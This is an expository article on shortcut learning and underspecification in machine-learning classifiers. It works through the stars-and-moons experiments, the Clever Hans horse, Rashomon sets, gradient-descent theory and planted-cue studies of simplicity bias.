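# Why a trained classifier can score well with a decision rule unlike a person's

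## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It may sort photographs by the animal they show, or chest X-rays by whether the patient has pneumonia. Nobody can write down an exact procedure for tasks like these, so developers use an algorithm to derive one from examples. Researchers have repeatedly found that the resulting procedure is nearly always right but has little in common with how a person would decide. For example, a classifier that correctly identifies cows in photographs may be responding to the grass under them, in which case it fails on a cow standing on a beach.

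A trained model's decision rule, or strategy, is the mapping it carries out from inputs to labels. A cue, or feature, is any property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as an outline, a background colour or a mark left by a scanner. The intended rule is the one designers have in mind when they set a task, most often the one a person would use. The claim is that a model can learn to score well using a different rule, and that the score does not show that it has done so.

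### How training arrives at a rule

Most of the classifiers in question are neural networks: layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes a transformed result to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and a training set, a collection of examples that each carry a label, the answer the developers want. For every example the network produces a probability for each category. A loss function then turns the mismatch between those probabilities and the labels into a single number. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for $n$ examples is

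$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y_i$ of input $x_i$. An optimiser changes the weights in small steps that lower $L$. The formula contains the inputs, the labels and the network's probabilities, and no term for how the network got from one to the other. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one relies on the cow and the other on the grass.

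Before training, developers set aside part of the data at random. The network's accuracy on these held-out examples is called its in-distribution (or i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed") score, because both parts of the data come from the same source. This test is meant to detect a network that has only memorised its training set. But if grass surrounds the cows in the training photographs, it also surrounds them in the held-out ones, so a network that relies on the grass can still score well.

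### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a simple task that makes the competing rules easy to see. They made 4,000 training images of 200 × 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. Three cues therefore predict the label: shape, which people would typically use; the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars; and location.

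They trained a fully connected network on these images, with three layers of 1,024 units. "Fully connected" means every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, so each pixel has its own weights. The network classified all the training images correctly and did well on new images with the same arrangement. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as random guessing between two classes, on 2,000 images in which the objects could appear anywhere.

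Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a fall to random guessing, but a network that still classifies by location would get the same figure without guessing. An object placed at random lands in one of the quarters where it appeared in training about half the time, and the location rule is then correct.

It is easy to see why location is within reach of such a network. Give each pixel in the two star quarters a weight of +1 and each pixel in the two moon quarters a weight of −1, add up the weights of the white pixels, and answer "star" if the sum is positive. One weighted sum does the whole job, whereas a shape rule has to recognise an outline wherever it turns up. (Counting white pixels also takes only one sum, so cheapness alone doesn't explain why the network ended up with location.)

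A second network, trained on the same images, scored 100% even when the objects were moved. It was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position, and it then averaged the results over the whole image, which discards almost all information about location. Its score doesn't show that it had learned shape. Moving an object changes neither its outline nor its number of white pixels, so the network could have been counting pixels, a task well suited to averaging over the image. Geirhos and colleagues say that varying the size of the objects would expose a pixel count, but they report no result for that test.

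### From all rules to the intended one

Decision rules can be sorted into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Some of these rules fit the training data, some of those also pass the in-distribution test, and the intended rule is one of those that pass both. The table applies this to the stars and moons example and adds a lookup table of stored images as a case of pure memorising.

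| Rule | Training images | New images, same arrangement | Objects moved | Objects resized in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Lookup table of training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

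Location and pixel count are shortcuts, which are rules that do well on data like the training data but fail where the intended rule would succeed. A distribution shift, a difference between the training inputs and the inputs a model later receives, can expose them. A stress test creates such a shift on purpose by changing one property of the inputs to find out which rule a model uses. Each of the two stress tests in the table detects one shortcut but misses the other, so a model that passes one test may still use the wrong rule.

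The intended rule is easy to state for stars and moons, but nobody can state it for most real tasks, which is why people use machine learning for them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

### The argument in four steps

1. Many different decision rules fit the same training data.
2. Rules that also fit new data from the same source get the same in-distribution score, so the score cannot show which of them a model has.
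3. The learner's inductive bias selects among them. This is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits equally well: architecture, loss, optimiser, starting weights. None of these contains a description of human reasoning.
4. Once the inputs change, the rules give different answers, and a model with an unintended rule can go wrong where a person would not.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly. This alone proves little, because most of those functions might differ only on images that nobody will ever meet, or training might find the intended one every time. The argument needs the stronger claim that ordinary training can return models with equal scores that behave differently on inputs people care about, a condition known as underspecification.

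The literature sometimes overstates its claims about the role of inductive bias. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the 2020 article, three of its authors wrote that location and shape are both valid solutions, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either. The training data give no such reason, but the network's architecture can. In their own experiment, two networks had the same images, loss and optimiser, and only the fully connected one failed when the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues also conclude in the 2020 article that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available. Unless someone measures ease separately from the outcome, that claim can't be proved false, because whatever a network learns will count as the easiest solution. They do list what makes a solution easy as an open problem.

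The claim that a model relies on a shortcut is incomplete unless it specifies the shift, meaning the change in inputs, under which the model fails. Bell and Wang point out that no function can hold up under every possible distribution, because any given correlation breaks down in some of them. They also found that researchers who call for rules that generalise rarely specify which data the rules should generalise to.

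### The same strategy assumption

People find it hard to imagine solving a difficult task in any way but their own. When a machine performs as well as they do, they tend to assume that it uses a similar method. Geirhos and colleagues call this the same strategy assumption. Psychologists encountered the same problem in studying animals long before there were neural networks to test.

The best-documented case is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolteacher. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and seemed able to add, read, use a calendar and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Pfungst showed Hans numbers on cards, the horse tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests if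 nobody did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the tests with both men knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31 right.

Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, which made him stop. Pfungst confirmed this by producing the signals at will. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. Asked for the sum of 3 and 4, Hans went on to 14 because Pfungst did not move until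 then. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result.

The public performances were, in effect, in-distribution tests. The questioner normally knew the answer, so a horse that watched heads would have scored as well as one that could do sums. Pfungst also describes a careless stress test. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked around them. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual sign.

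A second animal story circulates widely in this literature. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. They were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The Gradient places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. The 2020 article's only source, however, is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to one of its authors in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. The story illustrates the point, but it is much weaker evidence than Pfungst's records.

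Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use David Marr's three levels for describing any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what representations and processes it uses to solve it, and how it is physically realised. Equal success at the problem does not show that the processes are alike. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish "human-level", meaning equal or better accuracy, from "human-like", which for them means similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers. Geirhos (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that measures other than accuracy are most needed when two systems are both close to perfect accuracy, as networks and people are on ordinary object recognition. Errors are also hardest to compare in such cases, because there are few of them.

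Researchers now ask the same question about language models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved puzzles on coloured grids and stated in words the rule that turns one grid into the next. The experimenters scored the grids separately from the rules, and checked whether each rule captured the abstraction that the puzzle's designers intended. A model can write down a rule other than the one that produced its answer, so stating the intended rule doesn't prove that the model used it.

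### Overfitted, fragile, or merely unlike a person

Overfitting is the easiest of these faults to detect. An overfitted rule gives correct outputs on the training examples and wrong ones on held-out examples from the same source, so the in-distribution test reveals it, whereas a shortcut passes that test. The term "overfitting" is sometimes used more loosely. Bell and Wang describe a convention by which any model that relies on a correlation absent from the test data has "overfit". By that convention, the fully connected network overfitted the stars and moons, even though it did well on new images with the old arrangement.

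A rule can also differ from a person's without failing under a shift. Counting white pixels is an odd way to recognise a moon, but it works wherever the moon appears. In an example from nature, Bell and Wang note that the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. In medicine, developers may want a rule that differs from the doctor's if it catches what doctors miss. Human strategies can fail under a shift too, as when a student who has learned a chapter by rote does well on multiple-choice questions but badly on an essay.

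Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers on spurious correlations by the reason each gave for objecting to them, allowing more than one reason per paper. Failure to generalise came up in 126 papers, while only 53 objected that a person would not use the correlation. Just 12 relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious when it isn't causal.

To call a rule unlike a person's, we also need to know what people do, which benchmark labels don't always record. Ying and colleagues gave items from nine benchmarks to 117 participants, who agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time on average. On a task of telling supportive from unsupportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. These were mostly social and moral judgements, on which people can be expected to differ, and agreement about stars and cows is surely higher.

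Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), who apply the name Clever Hans to classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, judge whether a learned behaviour resembles a human's separately from whether it is deficient. Some of the behaviours they examined resembled human ones and some did not, and they considered only some of them deficient. One of their networks, trained on the video game Breakout, had learned to dig tunnels at the corners of the wall, an efficient strategy that human players also use.

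## Theory: why training data leave the decision rule open

Simple counting and algebra show that many rules fit the same training data and pass the same in-distribution test. It is harder to show mathematically that ordinary training produces the rules that fail when the inputs change.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose an input consists of ten yes/no cues, such as whether the object has a pointed outline or whether it lies in the upper half of the picture. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. A rule for two classes gives each input one of two labels, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. A rule that perfectly fits a training set of 100 distinct labelled inputs must give the right label to those 100 but may give either label to the other 924. That leaves $2^{924}$ rules, or about $10^{278}$. Each new labelled input halves this number, and only a training set with all 1,024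 inputs would reduce it to one.

Of the rules that fit the training data, half give any unseen input one label and half give it the other. If all of these rules are equally likely to be the true one, no learning algorithm can beat a coin toss outside the training set. This is the core of the "no free lunch" theorems. The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) relies on the learner having an error probability of one half on each unseen input. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) reaches the same result by pairing each labelling on which a classifier does well with an inverse labelling on which it does badly.

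A large held-out test reliably eliminates rules that are often wrong, but only for inputs of the kind it contains, and only if nobody used the test inputs to choose the rule. For example, a rule that errs on 1 in 1,000 inputs from the source has a probability of $0.999^{10000}$, about 1 in 22,000, of classifying 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs without a mistake.

Training and test data can't distinguish between rules that differ only on inputs the source never produces. If two of the ten cues always agree in the source, only 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs ever occur. Even if the training and test data covered all 512, $2^{512}$ rules would still have perfect scores, and they would differ only on inputs where the two cues conflict. Errors on rare inputs also barely lower the score. If the cues conflict in 1 input out of 1,000, a rule that gets all of those inputs wrong and all others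 right scores 99.9%.

### Two cues that always agree

With only two cues, the stars and moons task is simple enough to work through by hand. Let shape be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon, and let location be +3 or −3. Location has larger values to represent a cue that takes up more of the input, such as one carried by many pixels. In training the cues always agree, so every star is (1, 3) and every moon is (−1, −3). A linear rule computes $w_1 \times \text{shape} + w_2 \times \text{location}$ and outputs "star" if the result is positive.

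For a star the sum is $w_1 + 3w_2$, and for a moon it is $-(w_1 + 3w_2)$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 > 0$ therefore classifies all the training images correctly, along with all new images from the same source. There are infinitely many such pairs, and the table shows five of them with their scores after the locations are shuffled so that they no longer depend on the shape.

| Weight on shape | Weight on location | Score, cues agree | Score, location shuffled |
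|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The last pair has the wrong sign for shape but still scores perfectly while the cues agree. After shuffling, shape determines the answer only if $w_1$ is more than three times the size of $w_2$. About a fifth of the possible directions for a fitting pair of weights meet that condition, and in the rest location determines the answer. One image, a star in a moon's place (1, −3), is enough to tell the two groups apart. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises this idea as the smallest stress test that decides between two candidate models.

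Gradient descent, the basic optimiser, changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight grows. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = w_1 + 3w_2$ is the same for both kinds of image. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\frac{3}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Every step thus raises the location weight three times as much as the shape weight. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the first step gives the weights (0.5, 1.5), and later steps keep the ratio at 1:3. The larger weight also multiplies the larger input, so location contributes nine times as much to the sum as shape, and the rule follows location on every image. When the locations are shuffled, they match the shape half the time, so the rule scores 50%.

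This outcome depended largely on the scale of the inputs. Rescaling location to ±1/3 removes no information, but the same procedure then gives a rule that follows shape.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear rules on data that such a rule can classify perfectly. They proved that gradient descent on losses of this kind eventually approaches the same direction from any starting weights. This is the direction of the maximum-margin rule, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. Here those weights are (0.1, 0.3), with a length of about 0.32. A rule that uses location alone needs a length of 0.33, while the intended rule, which uses shape alone, needs a length of 1.

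The approach is extremely slow, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. If training starts from (5, 0), a pure shape rule, location outweighs shape only after about 7,700 steps of size 1, and the training score is 100% throughout. A developer who happened to stop well before then would have a sound rule. Soudry and colleagues add that a different optimiser, such as the widely used Adam, changes the direction that training approaches.

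Even the pair (4, 1) fails if the location changes enough. If a star's location moves to −5, the sum becomes 4 − 5 = −1, so the rule answers "moon". *GRIT* (2025) includes a general proof that if a linear rule puts any weight on an unstable direction, a large enough shift along that direction turns right answers into wrong ones, even when the stable part of the input stays the same.

Real cues seldom agree perfectly; some cows stand on beaches, for example. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the two-cue task when the cues conflict in a minority of training examples. The maximum-margin rule then gives location no weight, however rare the conflicts are. But gradient descent stopped after any finite time still gives location some weight, and gives it more when the cues agree more often. In their simulation,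 location's share of the weight barely changed even after long training.

Exceptions help even less when a model has other means of fitting them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues gave a linear model one cue that always matched the label, a second cue ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly but scored below 40% on data where the larger cue matched the label only 10% of the time. It used the larger cue for most training examples and fitted the hundred or so exceptions with the noise. Puli and colleagues proved that maximum-margin rules do this whenever the shortcut is strong enough, the exceptions few enough and the noise columns numerous enough, even with fewer weights than training examples.

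In this last case, unlike with the stars and moons, an ordinary held-out test would have shown that something was wrong, provided the developers knew that 100% accuracy was possible. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time where the large cue matched the label and about 30% of the time where it did not. That comes to roughly 84% on fresh data from the training source, compared with 100% for the rule that uses the reliable cue.

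### The Rashomon set

Long before deep learning, statisticians had found that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. In his main example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three equations that share almost no variables, so each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

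Breiman criticized the habit of fitting an equation and then reading it as a description of nature. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the consequence that analysts would be unable to determine which model generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all linear rules with two weights. Let $L(f, Z)$ be the loss of model $f$ on a random example $Z$, and let $f_{\text{ref}}$ be a reference model, usually the best one available. For a small margin $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

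$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the source of the data. In practice analysts replace that average with the average over the examples they have.

Fisher and colleagues also measured how much a given model depends on one cue. They scrambled the cue, so that it carried no information about the label but kept its usual range of values, and divided the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A result of 1 means that the model doesn't use the cue, and 2 means that scrambling the cue doubles the loss. Two members of the set can differ widely on this measure. In the two-cue task, the weights (5, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) both give a margin of 5 and therefore the same loss, but scrambling location leaves the loss of the first pair unchanged and multiplies that of the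 second by about 300.

The range of this measure over the whole set can also be narrow, and the data then partly constrain the decision rule. Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class they searched relied on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

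Computing the range for neural networks was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote. Complete Rashomon sets are available for only a few simple kinds of model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) names small decision trees and linear models. For their own experiments, Haghighat and colleagues ran several learning algorithms and collected the good models.

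### Underspecification in two simple models

A Rashomon set contains every accurate model in a class, including ones that nobody would obtain by training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) instead defines underspecification for a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model. A pipeline takes data from a training distribution $P$ and picks a predictor $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ by making the risk $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ small, where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. It is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ denotes this set of near-optimal predictors. Underspecification causes problems when the predictors in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on distributions other than $P$.

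Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as the share of a model class taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but disagree with one another on nearly every shifted input. Taken literally, this definition does not work for the two-class tasks they study. At least two of any three models must give the same label to any one input, so no more than two models can disagree with each other on nearly every input. In practice they use a more workable measure, the number of accurate models they can train while forcing each to respond to different features of the input.

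D'Amour and colleagues illustrate their definition with two models simple enough to analyse. The first forecasts an epidemic. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$), with

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early infection counts determine only this difference, not the separate values of $\beta$ and $D$.

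An illness with $\beta = 0.6$ that lasts 2 days and one with $\beta = 0.15$ that lasts 20 days both have an initial growth rate of 0.1 per day. Their later course depends on the product $\beta D$, the number of people whom one case infects at the start, which is 1.2 for the short illness and 3 for the long one. The equations give a peak of about 1.5% of the population infected at once for the short illness and about 30% for the long one.

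D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these equations, so the model had the right form and only $\beta$ and $D$ had to be recovered. They fitted both to early infections by gradient descent. The starting value for $D$ determined which pair they got, and two fits that matched the observed data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. More precise counts from the same weeks would only improve the estimate of the growth rate, which wouldn't help choose between the fits. Later counts would help once the number of susceptible people began to fall. Epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus, rather than simply waiting for those counts.

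The second model is closer to a neural network. It has one hidden layer and computes $f_W(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The first-layer weights $W$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights $\theta$. When the model has more hidden units than training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. D'Amour and colleagues take the one with the smallest norm, which is also the solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this solution as the regression counterpart of the maximum-margin rule.

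They then let the number of examples, units and input dimensions grow without limit in fixed proportions to get exact results. Two models with independently drawn $W$ have indistinguishable error on data like the training data, but the functions they compute are about as different as two functions with that error can be. For a given model with weights $W_0$, there is a small constant shift that roughly triples its error when added to every test input but hardly affects a model with a different $W$. Simulations with 80 input dimensions agreed with the formulas.

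This is stronger evidence than a count of possible rules, because the same training procedure produced both models and they differ only in chance choices. However, an adversary computed the shift from $W_0$. The other model has its own weak direction, so neither model is sound. The result also gives no reason to expect that a change of camera or hospital would shift the data along either weak direction.

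### When the misleading cue really does improve the score

In all these cases the classifier could have used a sound rule without losing accuracy, but that isn't always possible. D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when a model with the intended rule cannot reach the best in-distribution score because a misleading cue adds real information about the labels in the training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink is informative, and the most accurate rule has to use it. But the network can't rely on ink in a clinic where it examines lesions before any doctor has marked them.

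Suppose the look of a lesion gives the right answer 80% of the time and the ink gives it 90% of the time, with independent errors. The best rule follows the ink whenever the two disagree, and scores 90%. A rule that ignores the ink scores 80%, so any training procedure that works well will reject it.

The two kinds of failure should look different when models are retrained with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance choices in training). If the failure is structural, all the models should show the same defect, and their stress-test scores should all drop. If a sound rule scores equally well but training failed to select it, each run may learn a different rule. In-distribution scores would then stay similar across runs while stress-test scores varied. D'Amour and colleagues use that variation as their sign of underspecification.

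Getting the same rule from every training run doesn't show that the data determine the rule. On the two-cue task, gradient descent from zero always returns the location rule, although the shape rule scores just as well. This pipeline isn't underspecified by the strict definition, because it can return only one rule, but the data still leave the choice between the two open.

| Situation | In-distribution score of the sound rule | Stress-test scores after retraining |
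|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue adds real information | below the best | all low |
| Equal scores, chance decides | equal to the best | spread out |
| Equal scores, inductive bias always picks the shortcut | equal to the best | all low |

Removing the suspected cue and retraining can distinguish the top row from the bottom row, which retraining alone cannot do. Without the ink, the best possible score in the invented clinic drops from 90% to 80%, whereas a model trained on stars and moons without location still reaches 100%. This test works only if someone first suspects the right cue.

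### Rules that exist and rules that training reaches

Nearly all of the $10^{278}$ fitting rules label the unseen inputs without pattern, and there is no reason to think that the world, or a neural network, works like that. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make this reply to the no-free-lunch theorems in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They argue that the problems people want to solve have structure, so one general bias towards simple explanations can succeed on all of them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) is compatible with this. It describes generalisation as depending on how well an algorithm is aligned with the real world, and the theorems leave open how good that alignment is.

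A bias towards simplicity eliminates the patternless rules, but it helps much less in choosing between shape and location, or between cow and grass, because each of these is a simple rule that fits the training data. Theories about which of these rules training tends to produce have to be tested by experiment.

The size of the set of good models, or Rashomon set, is also a poor guide to how much its members differ. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) studies the proportion of a model class that falls inside this set. In the ten-cue example, only $2^{-100}$ of all rules fit the training data, yet those rules disagree with one another on every case outside it. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that varying a network's starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models, but more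 disagreement among them, than varying the order of the training examples.

None of these theorems shows that a real network, trained in the usual way on real photographs or medical records, will learn one of the troublesome rules. The linear results cover tasks whose cues someone specified in advance, and the random-feature result covers an infinitely wide network whose first layer isn't trained. Beyond these cases, researchers have to train many models and compare them, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image classifiers and genetic risk scores.

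## Experiments with planted cues: which rule training selects

Cow and grass are both simple cues, but one may be simpler, and training might favour it. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It is hard to study in photographs because nobody knows how many useful cues they contain, so experimenters build data with cues they choose, train a network on them, and test which cue its answers depend on.

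### Randomising one cue at a time

The experimenter generates examples in which two or more cues each predict the label perfectly, so a network could score 100% using any one of them or several together. After ordinary training, the experimenter randomises one cue in new test examples by giving each example the cue's value from another, much as Fisher and colleagues did, and leaves the other cues intact. If accuracy on a two-class task drops to 50%, the network depended on that cue alone. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because a network that combines many cues may manage without one of them, so it helps to run a second test that randomises all the other cues together.

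In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a cue as simpler if it needs fewer cuts to reach the best possible accuracy. Each cue is a single number, and a cut divides the number line at one point. In a linear cue, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a 5-slab cue, the classes alternate across five stretches of the line, so separating them takes four cuts.

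In one experiment, researchers trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on data with one linear cue and 249 complex ones, each a perfect predictor of the class. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other. Chance is 0.5 when the classes are equally common. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all 249 complex cues at once, but fell to 0.5 when they randomised only the linear cue.

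In smaller networks, the raw outputs stayed essentially the same after Shah and colleagues randomised every complex cue, so those cues didn't add to the networks' confidence either. The networks could have learned to use the slabs, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue scored 100% by using them. Convolutional and recurrent networks behaved in the same way. When the simplest cue was a 5-slab among 7-slabs, the networks relied on the 5-slab, so what matters is how simple a cue is compared with the others.

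The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks used the digit to classify these pictures perfectly, and randomising the vehicle did not change their accuracy. When trained on the vehicles alone, one of the four told them apart 95.4% of the time.

Networks can also learn a simpler rule when a more complex one would be more accurate. In another data set, the linear cue was uninformative in 10% of the examples, so a rule that used only this cue could score at most 95%, while each 7-slab cue still predicted every label. Fully connected networks scored 94% to 95% on held-out data and about 50% once the linear cue was randomised. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this. The networks' training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, above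 the 95% limit for the linear cue alone. They had presumably memorised many of the exceptions, much as the linear models of Puli and colleagues used columns of noise to fit exceptions.

### Colour, shape and faces

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested deep neural networks (DNNs) with more familiar cues than slabs, which have no obvious counterpart in ordinary vision. Their images show simple figures of varying colour, shape, scale and orientation on a black background. In the training set, each of three labels goes with one colour, one shape, one scale and one orientation. The test set contains all the combinations, and Scimeca and colleagues scored the answers four times, once with each cue as the correct answer. A network that classifies purely by colour scores 100% when colour is correct and 33.3% when any other cue is.

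A fully connected network came very close to this pattern, as did a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Results were similar across ten random starts. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of matched cues, scale became the main cue.

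All three architectures gave the same result here, whereas changing the architecture had changed the outcome in the stars and moons task. This may be because averaging over the whole image discards location, but none of the three architectures discards colour.

The results on photographs of faces were less clear. Ethnicity, gender and age group all predicted the label perfectly in training. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the greater reliance on ethnicity to skin colour, by analogy with the coloured figures. No cue alone could account for the networks' 100% accuracy on held-out faces where the three cues agreed, as they had in training. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but a majority vote of the three cues could also explain the result, since it would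 score 100% on those faces and 75% when tested on each cue separately.

### Predictivity and availability

Before training, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) set two properties of each cue so that they could separate how easy it is to learn from whether a network ends up using it. The properties are predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

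Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a core cue $z_c$ and a shortcut cue $z_s$. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. A cue's predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right class,

$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}(\mu/\sqrt{2})\right),$$

so a mean of 1.28 gives 90%. The network receives neither number directly. Its input is

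$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set availability. (In further experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a cue less available by passing it through layers of a random network first.) Since both cues are imperfect, even the best possible classifier may make some use of the shortcut. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier.

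When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more amplified one. They still relied too much on the shortcut when it was right only 85% of the time, provided it was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified cue. Linear models had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

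This differs from the linear two-cue example, where the scale of the inputs determined which cue the classifier relied on. Scale mattered there because the cues agreed perfectly, so many rules made no errors. With noisy cues, every linear rule makes mistakes and the loss has a single minimum, so multiplying a cue by 64 only divides its best weight by 64.

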